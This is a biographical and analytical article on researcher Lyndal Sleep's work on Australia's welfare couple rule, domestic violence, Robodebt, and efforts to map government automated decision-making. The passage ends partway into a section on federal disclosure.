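# Lyndal Sleep: from welfare law to automated decisions in social services

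## Sleep's career and the welfare system they study

Lyndal Sleep is an Australian social researcher who studies how governments decide who gets social security and how those decisions affect women in violent relationships. Their early work dealt mainly with the couple rule, the part of Australian welfare law that determines whether officials treat a claimant as single or as part of a couple. Later they turned to automated decision-making (ADM), in which a technical system makes all or part of an official decision. Sleep works at Central Queensland University and is an affiliate of Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S).

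Sleep's training covers sociology, social work, law and the social study of technology, according to ADM+S's *Dr Lyndal Sleep*. They use mostly qualitative methods: interviews, focus groups, workshops, close reading of documents, and observation of how services run. They often work with advocacy organisations, and most of their research concerns people who receive services.

### From Centrelink penalties to the couple rule

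Much of this work begins with Centrelink, the government service that pays Australian social security benefits. Centrelink looks at what a claimant and any partner earn and own. Unemployed claimants also have duties, such as applying for a set number of jobs or answering Centrelink's letters. When Sleep began their research, Australians called a failure to meet one of these duties a breach, and claimants lost money for it.

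*Pulling down their breaches* (Sleep, 2003) describes the penalties in force in October 2002, when a single unemployed adult received about $375 a fortnight (all sums here are in Australian dollars). A first breach of the work-related rules cut the payment by 18 per cent for 26 weeks, a loss of $877. A third breach stopped the payment for eight weeks, a loss of about $1,500. The government had introduced these rates in 1997, partly because officers at Centrelink's predecessors had been reluctant to apply a harsher scale that left people with nothing after a first breach. Welfare groups complained that the new scale made penalties too easy to impose. The Australian Council of Social Service, a national advocacy body, reported that penalties had risen by 189 per cent in three years.

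Breaches had more than tripled since 1996, but formal appeals had not grown to match, and Sleep wanted to know why more of the people losing money were not contesting it. They studied a single Centrelink office, interviewing people, collecting documents and mapping the office's layout, then compared their findings with several explanations from the social policy literature. The best fit came from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that modern institutions govern people by watching them and handling each one as a separate case. The office made heavy use of both techniques, but they often failed. Sleep concluded that the welfare reforms of the day showed "undue confidence" in the government's ability to steer individual claimants. Because the thesis covers only one office, it is better evidence of how the penalties worked there than of why appeals stayed low across the country.

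The thesis was for a Master of Arts in sociology and anthropology at Edith Cowan University in Western Australia. Sleep already had a Bachelor of Science from Griffith University in Queensland, and by 2008 they had returned there as a doctoral candidate in politics and public policy, according to the author notes in Tranter, Sleep and Stannard (2008), *The Cohabitation Rule*. Sleep wrote this article on the couple rule with a legal scholar and a welfare-rights solicitor. *The Cohabitation Rule* returns to the puzzle of the missing appeals. In 2005–06 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), the body that reviewed federal decisions on their merits, dealt with 656 social security applications, and 315 of them ended in a changed decision. People who reached the tribunal therefore had close to an even chance of a changed decision, but most people with a grievance never got that far.

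Sleep completed a doctorate at Griffith in 2016. The thesis, *Sex-snooping in Australian social welfare provision*, was about the lived experience of the couple rule, according to Sleep's CQUniversity staff profile. The profile also lists the universities of Wollongong and Melbourne but does not indicate whether Sleep studied or worked at either.

Sleep has also researched subjects other than benefits. Their publication list at the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) includes a Gold Coast evaluation of Partners in Recovery, a government programme that linked people with severe mental illness to support services. The evaluation took place in late 2015, around the end of Sleep's doctoral years.

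Sleep was a research fellow at Griffith's Law Futures Centre by August 2019, when The New Daily (2019) interviewed them. An early-career grant from Australia's National Research Organisation for Women's Safety (ANROWS) paid for their main project there. *Domestic violence, social security and the couple rule* (Sleep, 2019) reports the results, based on tribunal decisions in cases that involved violence and a dispute over the claimant's relationship. The legal academics Heather Douglas and Zoe Rathus acted as mentors.

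### The move to ADM+S and Central Queensland

Sleep's next post was a postdoctoral fellowship with ADM+S, in the University of Queensland's School of Social Science. CQUniversity says the fellowship lasted two years and Sleep left in 2023, which suggests a start in about 2021. Sleep and Paul Henman, a professor at the University of Queensland, wrote up the proceedings of an ADM+S workshop held in November 2020. This doesn't necessarily mean Sleep started earlier, because Sleep could have worked on the paper long after the workshop. Dela Cruz (2022), in *Working Paper*, announced the paper only in May 2022.

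At ADM+S, Sleep helped compile inventories of automated systems in Australian and Asia-Pacific social services, and looked for ways to study how vulnerable people experience these systems. Sleep also began to connect automation with domestic violence, which they had studied earlier.

In late 2023 Sleep moved to Central Queensland University as a senior lecturer in its Queensland Centre for Domestic and Family Violence Research. *Dr Sleep joins CQU’s Queensland Centre for Domestic and Family Violence Research* (Chapman, 2024) describes the job as mostly research and supervising research students. Sleep told Chapman that services for people facing violence were also going digital, and that they hoped to bring experience of both fields to the centre.

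### What ADM+S is, and what counts as automated

The Australian Research Council, the government body that funds most university research outside medicine, funds ADM+S as one of its centres of excellence, which are large, long-running collaborations between universities. UNSW (2019), the University of New South Wales, announced that October that it was taking part and valued the whole centre at $71.1 million. The centre opened in 2020 and has funding until 2027. Julian Thomas directs it, and its headquarters are at RMIT University in Melbourne. UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society* lists nodes at eight universities. The centre's researchers include lawyers, sociologists, media scholars and computer scientists.

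The centre divides part of its research by field, and Henman leads the work on social services. According to the University of Queensland, Henman has degrees in both social policy and computer science and has worked in the public service, an unusual background for the subject. Sleep knew Henman's research long before joining the centre, since the 2008 article had cited Henman on the surveillance of unemployed people.

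ADM+S's *ADM in Child and Family Services* (2021) records the working definition of ADM that Henman gave when opening the November 2020 workshop. Under this definition, ADM means using software to take over all or "parts of" a decision that a person would otherwise make, which covers a wide range of systems. Joanna Redden, a media researcher who spoke at the same event, described a trial in the London borough of Hackney that pooled records from several agencies to find children at risk of abuse or neglect. The plan was to send social workers a monthly risk profile of the families that seemed most in need. A social worker would still decide what to do about a family, but software would make part of the decision by choosing which families came to their attention.

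Redden's account of Manchester describes a borderline case for the definition. The city's database joined 16 sets of records so that caseworkers could look back over five years of a family's dealings with public services. It made no predictions, and this use alone is only record-keeping. But the council also used the database to identify families who met the criteria of a national funding programme, and sorting people against criteria is part of decision-making, however simple the software.

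ADM doesn't have to involve AI either. In the interview with Chapman, Sleep gave parking fines and automatically generated emails as everyday examples. A fixed rule can handle either one, such as sending a second notice if no payment has arrived by the due date. A program that follows such a rule can decide that someone owes money without learning from data or estimating a probability.

Almost any office software does part of some decision, so a researcher who takes this broad definition literally will struggle to know where to stop. The case for keeping it broad is that the harm to a claimant does not depend on how sophisticated the program is. ADM+S's *Social services* describes the wider dispute over automation. Supporters, including the OECD, expect it to save money, reduce human error and bias, and fit services more closely to each person. Critics answer that people with complicated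 lives need the judgement of trained staff, and that poor and disadvantaged people will be harmed most by any bias or surveillance because they depend most on these services.

### Robodebt

Australia had a very large test case for that dispute while Sleep was still working on the couple rule. A scheme popularly known as Robodebt automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Its central calculation was a division, and it used no AI.

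Centrelink calculated benefits fortnightly, so claimants had to report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office held totals reported by employers, often for a whole year. Centrelink had checked its records against the tax office's before Robodebt, and in 2008 Tranter and colleagues described this data-matching as a usual starting point for its couple-rule investigations. At that time, a mismatch generally gave an officer a reason to make enquiries. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in 2016, removed most of that human work.

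A computer compared the tax office's total with the income the person had reported to Centrelink. If the tax figure was higher, the person received a letter asking them to confirm or correct it. If they did not reply, or could not produce the payslips, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights of the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using that average and issued a demand for the difference.

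In an invented example, someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no other income. They report this truthfully. Averaging spreads their $26,000 income across the year at $1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have earned a wage while they were unemployed. If the benefit was $500 a fortnight and a $1,000 wage would have reduced it to $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,200, even though the person owes nothing.

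Income averaging is reliable only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, which people who move in and out of casual work seldom do. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink to claimants, who had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

Some people did appeal, and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a welfare-law scholar who sat on the AAT and whose theories Sleep had tested in the master's thesis, ruled that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in court. It cancelled or recalculated debts in the cases it lost and carried on with the rest. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them. The low appeal rates that had puzzled Sleep in 2003 helped the scheme survive, because each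 successful appeal helped only the person who brought it.

A Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, and the court declared the demand against Amato invalid. In May 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected on that basis. That November it settled a class action for a further $112 million. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, said the government had unlawfully raised debts of about $1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

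A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging probably had no basis in the legislation. That evidence helped the claimants reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another $475 million.

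## The couple rule and the path to automated decisions

Australian social security pays two people less if they are a couple than if they are both single. In May 2018 a single parent could receive up to $762.40 a fortnight in Parenting Payment, and a parent with a partner up to $492.80, according to Sleep's 2019 study. The justification is that couples save money by sharing rent and bills. Because Centrelink assesses partners jointly, one partner's wage can also reduce the other's payment to nothing, even if the earner never shares it. The tax system, by contrast, taxes each partner on their own income.

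The Department of Social Services, which sets the policy that Centrelink applies, uses one definition of a couple for every payment. It covers people who are married, in a registered relationship or in a de facto one, unless they live apart permanently or indefinitely. The hard cases involve people who never married, or who say they have separated. For these, section 4(3) of the Social Security Act 1991 lists five factors:

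- the financial aspects of the relationship, such as joint property, pooled money and how the two people split daily expenses
- the nature of the household, including who looks after the children and who does the housework
- the social aspects, such as whether friends regard the two as a couple
- any sexual relationship
- the nature of their commitment, including how long the relationship has lasted and whether they expect it to continue.

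Officials must consider all five factors, along with anything else relevant, and then judge the relationship as a whole. No single factor is decisive, and there is no minimum score. In the 2006 case *Pelka*, Justice French of the Federal Court told decision-makers to work through every factor, but accepted that they "could quite reasonably come up with different answers" on the same facts.

A claimant whom Centrelink judges to be in a couple may lose some or all of their payment. If Centrelink decides that the relationship began before the claimant declared it, the claimant may also have to repay past benefits, and prosecutors can charge them with fraud. Tranter and colleagues report that in 2004–05 Centrelink claimed 2,540 debts of this kind and considered prosecution in 889 cases. It sent 192 to prosecutors, who took 105 to court and won them all. The debt is separate from the criminal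 charge, so a person can serve a prison sentence and still owe the money.

### How a vague rule leads to intrusive investigation

Sleep, Kieran Tranter and John Stannard first wrote about the rule in a 2006 article subtitled *The more things change the more they stay the same*. They had already noticed that officials could treat a report of domestic violence as evidence of a relationship. Their 2008 article explains why the rule produces this kind of investigation.

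The argument starts from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that people can only follow a law if its requirements are clear. The couple rule's requirements never have been. Before 1990 it excluded a woman "living with a man as his wife", and departmental officers worked out for themselves what the phrase meant. Parliament then added the five factors to make decisions less arbitrary, but still let officials consider any evidence and weigh it as they chose. Because officers have to judge a whole relationship and cannot know in advance which facts will matter, they have a reason to collect everything.

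Tranter and colleagues read 79 AAT decisions from 2005 to 2007 and found that Centrelink officers had gathered bank records, leases, hospital admission forms, school enrolments, car registrations and electricity accounts. The officers had also questioned neighbours and landlords, and had people's homes watched. The researchers also interviewed 16 claimants, 15 of them women. One, whom they call Rachel, described two officers working through a folder of questions they already had the answers to: "Centrelink knew every car I had registered, every house I lived in."

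There is good evidence that the rule was hard to apply consistently. In 2005–06 Centrelink's own review officers overturned 47 per cent of the couple decisions they reviewed, compared with 32 per cent of all reviewed decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also attributed the high rate of successful reviews to subjective judgement.

Tranter and colleagues also argue that claimants put up with the rule because the investigations frighten them. They draw on Fuller, who expected people to resist an unclear law unless officials coerced them into accepting it, and note that couple decisions made up less than 5 per cent of social security appeals. This part of the argument is weaker. In 2004–05 claimants asked for 1,528 internal reviews of couple decisions, in a year when Centrelink claimed 2,540 couple debts. The two figures cover different sets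 of cases, since a person can challenge a refusal that creates no debt, but they give little reason to think that people stayed silent. The interviews do support the claim of intimidation, though the researchers found all 16 people through a welfare-rights network, where they were more likely to meet people with bad experiences. In one case the AAT found that a woman had signed a confession under duress.

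### The 2019 study of domestic violence cases

In the ANROWS study, Sleep examined what happens when the alleged partner is violent. Sleep searched a public legal database for couple rule decisions that used words such as "violence", "abuse", "police" or "control", and found 73 AAT decisions from 1992 to 2016. After dropping three that did not fit, Sleep coded the other 70 for the woman's circumstances and patterns in the abuse. In 59 of the 70, the abuser was the alleged partner.

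Financial abuse appeared in 24 of those 59 decisions. In one, a forged signature had made a woman Sleep calls Sandra the co-borrower on her husband's car loan, and the loan papers then counted as evidence of shared finances.

In 25 decisions the abuser controlled information about the woman. Another woman, Sally, had moved from a women's shelter into public housing. Her former partner gave her address as his postal address without her permission. The AAT accepted the documents as part of the evidence that they were a couple, and she was left with a debt of $50,861.32.

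Control over housing appeared in 27 decisions, and Ava's case shows how it becomes evidence of a relationship. Ava was raising two grandchildren and lived in her abusive husband's house. She said she stayed "only because there was less risk of abuse" if she did. Living at the same address bears on the second factor, the nature of the household, and the tribunal also treated the shared home as a sign of commitment, the fifth factor. Ava argued that the threat of violence made her situation exceptional, but the tribunal disagreed and upheld Centrelink's decision to cancel her Parenting Payment, which took away the income she would have needed to leave.

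The most common pattern was the use of police, court or hospital records, which appeared in 41 of the 59 decisions. Sleep had written about these records in a 2018 article, *Entrapment and institutional collusion*. Police write a report after a violent incident partly to protect the victim, but Centrelink has legal power to obtain it. If the report gives a shared address or describes the two people as partners, it can help to establish a debt. A woman called Ariana had to repay $134,520.85 after a decision that relied partly on police reports to show where her abuser lived. In Sandra's case, the tribunal went further and used the number of assaults as evidence. It said her hospital admissions and the police visits showed that her husband was at her home "on many occasions".

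Sleep calls this institutional collusion, but accepts that officials may not intend it. Sleep argues that the system lets an abuser use its power, because a man who can influence whether his former partner keeps her income has another way to control her. The same records can also help a claimant, because a protection order may show that a couple had separated.

Across all 70 decisions, the AAT found a couple in 49, no couple in 17 and a couple for part of the period in four. (The study twice gives the first figure as 43, but only 49 fits the total.) Section 24 of the Act lets an official treat someone as single for a special reason, and sections 1236 and 1237 allow the government to write off or waive a debt. Sleep lists only eight decisions in which any of these provisions helped the claimant.

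The women often had other disadvantages. Twenty-eight lived in rural or remote areas, 26 had a disability and 18 came from migrant or non-English-speaking backgrounds. These disadvantages could make it harder to avoid looking like part of a couple. Mary was too ill to care for her children alone and feared that they would go into foster care, so she asked her estranged husband to help, despite a restraining order against him. His time at her home counted against her, and she had to repay the full debt. Three women in the sample had gone to prison, all for breaking the couple rule.

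Almost every published decision also included names, addresses or other details that could help an abuser find the woman. Sleep's most immediate recommendation was to remove these details, as New Zealand already did.

### Ruka and the New Zealand alternative

New Zealand offered a possible model. It has a similar rule, but also a precedent on violence, *Ruka v Department of Social Welfare*, reported in 1997. Ruka had claimed benefits as a single person between 1977 and 1992 while living with a man who abused her physically, sexually and financially. The authorities charged her with failing to declare the relationship. The Court of Appeal quashed the charges, and lawyers later took the case to mean that a relationship counts for benefits only if it involves both companionship and economic commitment.

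Sleep examined 19 decisions by New Zealand's Social Security Appeals Authority that involved violence, and none of them used *Ruka* to find that the woman was single. The *Ruka* exception was meant to recognise how abuse distorts a relationship, but the authority turned it into a test of how badly someone had been hurt. It compared each woman's injuries with Ruka's and found them less severe. One woman, Bonnie, said her partner had put his hands around her neck several times, but the authority ruled that the violence fell "well short" of what Ruka had suffered. It also considered whether Bonnie had provoked him.

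These 19 cases cannot show how often *Ruka* helped women earlier in the process. If benefit officers accepted that a violent relationship did not count, the woman had no reason to appeal. Sleep considers this possibility but doubts it, because some of the violence in the appeals was already severe. Under Work and Income's more recent guidance, *Emotional commitment*, New Zealand benefit staff should take extra care in judging commitment when a client reports family violence.

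### What the tribunal decisions can prove

The same problem affects the Australian figures. A case reaches the AAT only after the claimant or the department has lost an earlier decision and appealed. The figures therefore leave out women whose accounts Centrelink believed at the start, as well as those who gave up. The 49 findings of a couple do not mean that Centrelink reaches the same result in seven out of ten cases involving violence.

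Sleep acknowledges that the decisions are not statistically representative of the whole system, but argues that the counts are underestimates. That is reasonable for the number of women affected, since many never appeal. For example, Sleep found only two Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander women in the sample and suspects that distrust of official bodies kept others from appealing. But the proportions are not necessarily underestimates, because "police" was one of the search terms, which made the search more likely to find decisions that mentioned police records. The claimant or her alleged partner also supplied the records in some of the 41 decisions, so not all of them are cases where Centrelink used a woman's call for help as evidence against her.

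Published reasons are also incomplete. They contain only what a tribunal member thought worth recording, and a woman may have kept quiet about abuse or never been asked about it. When the reasons barely discuss violence, a reader cannot tell whether the member ignored it or heard little about it.

The study still makes a good case for using AAT decisions. The AAT makes each decision again, using the evidence that was before Centrelink and anything new, so its reasons show what officials collected and how they used it. Anyone can look up the same decisions and check the coding, and women don't have to describe the abuse again to a researcher. Most importantly, each decision is firm evidence that officials reasoned in a particular way about a particular person. Ava's case shows that an abuser's control can become evidence of a relationship, and the other cases show that hers was not isolated.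 It remains unknown how often this happens in ordinary Centrelink decisions.

### Interviews and changes to the official guide

In a later study, the Brotherhood of St. Laurence (2025), an Australian anti-poverty charity, interviewed 22 women living in Victoria and found similar problems. One had struggled to prove that her marriage was over because she still shared a house with her husband, and she had no money of her own to move out. Another said, "If I had more money, I would have left sooner." Kabare (2025), in *Entangled*, reports that women found it hard to gather evidence of violence while still living with the abuser, and that long delays in decisions added to the danger. The interviews cannot establish the missing national rate, because they cover only 22 women in one state, but they could include women whose cases never reached a tribunal.

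The government has meanwhile changed its Social Security Guide, the handbook officials use to apply the Act. By the time of the ANROWS study, the Guide already classed economic abuse as a form of domestic violence and stated that violence "may" indicate there was no relationship. It also barred staff from contacting the other person if there were signs of violence. An older version of the Department of Social Services' *Determining separation under one roof* shows how much discretion remained. It gave statements from independent professionals more weight than those from family and friends, which is difficult for a woman who has hidden the abuse from everyone. But it also listed police reports and court orders restricting contact among the factors in deciding whether a couple had separated.

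A further change came while Amanda Rishworth was social services minister. The Canberra Times reported that the Guide would now explicitly tell officials to consider violence when deciding whether someone was in a couple. Leanne Ho of Economic Justice Australia, which had campaigned for the change, said Centrelink had sometimes treated a man's control of the bank account, or his presence at all of a woman's appointments, as a sign that they were a couple. Under the new guidance, she said, such behaviour should count as evidence of abuse. The Department of Social Services lists the amendments as finished and says the internal instructions for Centrelink staff now match them.

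This addresses much of Sleep's criticism, but the Guide only explains the law. Section 4(3) still does not mention violence, and in 2019 Sleep told The New Daily that the Act itself should. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Member of a couple* records an earlier, more far-reaching suggestion that, where there is family violence, officials should start by assuming that a couple does not pool its money.

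In the longer term, Sleep proposes assessing everyone individually, which would remove the need for the rule. The Brotherhood also wants equal support for single and partnered adults. The obvious objection is the cost of paying the single rate to people who really do share their expenses, and Sleep asked for someone to calculate that cost.

### From the couple rule to the digital persona

Sleep's work on the couple rule was already partly about data. The 2019 study describes an abuser who controls a woman's records as controlling her "data double", a term from surveillance research for the version of a person held in electronic records. Sleep (2023), in *Female dependents, individual customers and promiscuous digital personas*, develops this into a history of the rule, identifying three ways it has governed women since the 1970s and arguing that each new one was added to those before it.

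Under the first, the state treats women as dependents. It supports a woman in place of a husband and expects her to be thrifty and sexually faithful in return. Tranter and colleagues describe a 1976 case that fits this well. Officials decided that a Mrs Baxter was living as her housemate's wife, partly because she had taken his surname, although she may have done so to hide from a violent former husband. The officials visited her home unannounced and questioned her about her sex life.

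The second treats women as independent individuals who are responsible for their own choices. Sleep connects it with the 1991 Act, which made the rule gender-neutral. Meredith, one of the women interviewed for the 2008 article, had married a friend so that her abusive former partner could not trace her by name. The marriage led to a debt of more than $50,000. A Centrelink officer asked why an intelligent woman like her had not simply changed her name by deed poll. The officer was treating the marriage as a poor decision by someone with time to compare her options, but Meredith described herself as sick and weighing 43 kilograms.

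In the third, officials and their computers assemble a "digital persona" from the traces of a woman's daily life, and this persona can appear to have a secret partner. In Sally's case, her former partner's use of her address was enough to create a record that they lived together, and it looked the same as one left by a couple who had chosen to share a home. Social media is another source of such traces. Sleep had examined it with Tranter in *Social media in social security decision-making in Australia*, where they ask in the subtitle whether it is "an archive of truth".

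The three ways of governing contradict one another. A woman has to rely on a man's income as if she were his dependent, yet she is personally liable for the debt if she fails to declare him. The data may then place her in a relationship she says has ended.

Automation is used to collect and compare these records. Robodebt could calculate a debt by dividing a year's income, but no such calculation can establish whether two people are a couple. Software can still select people for investigation. Apart from those prompted by tip-offs, couple investigations usually began with the same kind of data-matching that Robodebt later used. Under Henman's definition of ADM, that selection is part of the decision. An officer may later ask why a man's name is linked to a woman's address, but the match does not show whether she agreed to the link.

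## Mapping automated decisions in government and social services

A woman flagged by a data match may never learn that software selected her. Researchers can also be unaware of automated systems, and they cannot study how these systems treat people until they know which ones exist. Sleep helped compile an inventory of such systems at ADM+S and later criticised inventories for leaving out the people whose lives the systems affect.

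### The 2022 inventory

In *Mapping ADM in Australian social services*, Sleep, Coco and Henman (2022) aimed to give other researchers a first baseline dataset of the kinds of ADM that Australian social services were using. Brooke Ann Coco is a doctoral student at RMIT University. According to ADM+S's *Mapping ADM Machines in Australia and Asia-Pacific*, the team scraped government websites and reports, major media outlets and the specialist IT press, and pieced together a history of each system. They also interviewed developers and "user stakeholders". Academics elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific mapped systems in their own countries, because ADM+S wanted evidence beyond Europe and North America.

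To describe all the systems in the same terms and compare them, the team developed a framework for ADM from the OECD's framework for describing AI systems. They needed a new one because some ADM, including Robodebt, uses no AI. Sleep and colleagues also treated each system as social, cultural and political as well as technical. A purely technical description of Robodebt would leave out the policy of raising a debt when people did not reply, which caused much of the harm.

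The team applied the framework to 29 case studies and concluded that Australian social services used ADM extensively. The systems varied widely in type, sophistication, function, purpose and country of origin. The 29 cases are good evidence of that variety but weaker evidence of how much automation there was, because nobody knows how many systems the team could have found. The team would probably have missed any system that no agency had announced and no journalist had noticed. Sleep and colleagues wrote of a "desperate need" for more mapping in social services and across government.

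### Counter-mapping

Sleep soon critiqued this kind of work in *From making automated decision making visible to mapping the unknowable human* (2022), arguing that mapping is always a political act. The article draws on critical cartography, a branch of geography that studies how maps serve the people who make them. Every map leaves out some things because of its purpose. For example, a road map for drivers may leave out footpaths.

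Government websites and developers are obvious sources for an inventory of ADM, but an agency introducing a new system usually explains what it will save and how much faster it will be. A researcher who copies those explanations into a database presents promotional claims as findings. Sleep criticises maps of ADM for reinforcing the prevailing talk of efficiency, cost cutting and industriousness, along with the future that ADM's promoters imagine.

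Such a map does not show the people subject to the decisions. Sleep blames this on an "over-confident calculability", the assumption that the data include everything that matters about a person. Sally's records, for example, did not show that she had never agreed to let her former partner use her address. Sleep had earlier found a similar "undue confidence" in the welfare reforms of 2002.

Sleep proposes counter-mapping as a remedy. In geography, this usually means people drawing their own map of the land they live on to contest an official one. Sleep quotes Hodgson and Schroeder's 2002 definition of it as mapping "against dominant power structures, to further seemingly progressive goals". For automated decision-making, it means setting service users' accounts of a system against the official description.

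Sleep did this in a later article for the *Journal of Sociology*, *‘This is NOT human services’*. Sleep modelled it on Redden's study of big data in Canadian government, which contrasted the government's public statements about its data projects with other accounts of them. Sleep used document analysis, interviews and web scraping to look for descriptions of ADM that differed from the official ones. Service users described automated decisions as oppressive, harmful, punitive and "inhuman(e)". The last term combines the complaints that no human was involved and that the treatment was cruel.

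Sleep claims only that a researcher who looks past the official story can find such accounts, and a few clear ones are enough to establish that. Even a large number wouldn't show how common the experience is, because web scraping reaches only people who have written something online. People with a wrongful debt have more reason to write than people whose payments arrived on time, so the method may exaggerate the harm. It may also miss the worst cases, since people who are ill, homeless or without internet access are unlikely to post about Centrelink. A random sample of the people subject to a system would give a better estimate, but an outside researcher would need the agency's help to draw one.

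It is also hard to separate the software from the policy behind it. Centrelink's penalties in 2002 were severe even though officers imposed them by hand, and an unfair rule is unfair whether a person or a program applies it. A claimant can say that a decision felt punitive without knowing whether the program, the legislation or an official made it so. Finding out requires the technical description that an ordinary inventory provides, so counter-mapping works better alongside mapping than as a replacement for it.

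Another objection is that a counter-map is also selective. A researcher who sets out to amplify critical voices will find criticism, and may overlook a claimant who was glad to avoid a queue. Hodgson and Schroeder's word "seemingly" allows for this possibility.

Even so, Robodebt is a good argument for the method. An inventory could have described it quite accurately as a data-matching system for recovering overpayments, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the debts were wrong, though people who still had their payslips could see it at once.

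### The New South Wales survey

The 2022 team had relied heavily on published material. For the next inventory, ADM+S could question agencies directly, with funding and support from the New South Wales Ombudsman, an independent watchdog for the state's public bodies. ADM+S counts the Ombudsman's growing attention to the subject as a benefit of the 2022 project, although the Ombudsman had already published a report on automation and administrative law in 2021. In that report, the Ombudsman urged agencies to be open about their systems, but neither state agencies nor local councils had any specific duty to report them.

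*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. Sleep is one of its eight authors. According to ADM+S's *Mapping automated decision-making tools in administrative decision-making in NSW*, Henman and Sleep led the mapping stage, which built on their social services inventory. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino led the analysis of legal and other risks. The wider team included Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt's averaging in 2017.

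The researchers defined ADM about as broadly as Henman had in 2020, but looked only at administrative decisions affecting people in the state. They left out purely internal processes, transport logistics and clinical decisions in health care. They surveyed officials until October 2023, searched websites and annual reports for terms such as "algorithm" and "decision support", and interviewed public servants for case studies. The survey produced these figures:

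| | Contacted | Responded | Reported using or planning ADM | Systems reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State departments and agencies | 206 | 77 | 46 | 136 |
| Local councils | 128 | 35 | 14 | 77 |

About a third of the state systems and 23 of the council systems were still being planned, developed or trialled. Every state government portfolio reported at least one system, which supports the researchers' conclusion that ADM is widespread.

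The proportions are less informative. Only 22 per cent of the state bodies contacted answered, and 60 per cent of those used or planned to use ADM. There is no way to tell what the rest would have said, since agencies might not have replied because they had no ADM or because they had so many systems that the survey was too much work. The Transport portfolio and the Communities and Justice portfolio reported a great deal of ADM and also published the most about it. Weatherall and colleagues point out that these portfolios may automate more than others, or may just be more willing to disclose it.

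The search of public documents found 150 possible systems at 67 councils, about twice the number that councils had reported, which suggests that the survey missed many. None of the three rural councils that answered the survey reported any ADM, but the search found at least one possible system in every category of council, including rural ones. The researchers are cautious about these results because a website may describe a system that the council has since abandoned or never introduced, and the wording is often too vague to classify. For state bodies, the search found that descriptions of automation peaked around 2010, long before the current interest in AI, and that most of these came from Communities and Justice.

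Many of the reported systems were mundane. One regional council had an online tool that told residents whether they needed a permit to prune a tree. The Architects Board sent out automatic renewal reminders. But Corrective Services used a partly automated decision tree to classify prisoners, and planned to add predictive analytics. Misclassifying a prisoner could endanger the public or harm the prisoner. The system closest to Sleep's own field was a planned tool, to be developed with a university, for predicting whether a child's placement in out-of-home care would be stable.

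Most of the technology was fairly simple. Officials classified 99 state systems by technology, and 45 of these used structured decision-making. This suggested to the researchers that software often supported officials without replacing them. Councils used full automation more, generally for repetitive tasks. The survey also recorded early interest in generative AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including a trial that used it to summarise public submissions.

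### Why the researchers did not call it a count

Weatherall and colleagues describe their work as "a mapping, not a counting" because it is often unclear where one system ends and another begins. A large database that drives several automated decisions could count as one system or several. The team accepted whatever public servants regarded as a system, so two agencies with identical software could report different totals. The systems' purposes also overlap. For example, a council camera that helps drivers find a parking space can also catch those who overstay.

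For the same reason, the total of 213 reported systems means little by itself. It also gives the tree-pruning tool and the prisoner classification system equal weight. Some of the planned systems will replace existing software, so comparing their number with the number already in use does not show that ADM will grow by half in three years.

Knowing that a system exists also does not show whether it is lawful. The researchers obtained 26 more detailed responses about individual systems. Agencies had usually tested these systems for accuracy, but relatively few had checked whether people with disabilities could use them. Fewer than half had involved lawyers in the design, which makes an unnoticed mistake more likely. One council reported no explicit authorisation or guidance for its licence-plate recognition.

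The case study of online birth registration illustrates such a mistake. The law prohibits obscene or offensive names, and a journalist found a gap in how the fully automated system applied that rule. Checking that a form is complete is easy to automate, but deciding whether a name is offensive takes judgement, and the couple rule would be much harder still to automate.

### Would a public register help?

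The NSW Ombudsman published the research in March 2024 with a compendium of individual systems. Its report, *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*, describes the research as the first attempt at such a comprehensive public account in the state and, as far as the office knew, in any Australian jurisdiction. The compendium amounts to a one-off register, and it is less clear whether governments should keep a permanent one.

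The first argument for it is that voluntary disclosure works poorly. More than 60 per cent of the state bodies contacted did not answer a survey that the Ombudsman had initiated and funded. Agencies reported further systems when the Ombudsman's office followed up, so at least some of those that had not answered had ADM systems. Weatherall and colleagues argue that without better information, the public cannot hold agencies to account and watchdogs cannot supervise them. Agencies also miss the chance to learn from one another, which may discourage useful automation and let bad practice continue.

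A legal duty to register systems would probably deal with most of the missing replies, but officials could still be unsure where one system stops and the next starts, and some may not realise that their software counts as ADM. The researchers searched public documents partly to catch such cases. A register also needs constant updating, and some agencies had already withheld details, citing commercial confidentiality. For these reasons, Weatherall and colleagues ask policymakers to weigh a register's limitations as well as its benefits. They also suggest naming an officer or team responsible for ADM in each organisation and using existing reporting requirements.

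For a claimant, the most serious limitation of a register is that it lists systems and not decisions. The New South Wales researchers found that people may not know when an agency has used ADM in their case. An entry might show that an agency compares addresses, but a woman under investigation would still not know whether a match had led officers to her. If agencies write the entries, Sleep's criticism of inventories also applies to the register. A register would still be worth having, because claimants, lawyers and journalists have to know that a system exists before they can ask how it works. But it would need a way to add what service users report about each system.

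### Federal disclosure in 2026

The New South Wales study did not cover Centrelink, which is a federal service. Federal law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001, when parliament added section 6A to the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision that an officer could make under social security law. On its face, this would include decisions under the couple rule.

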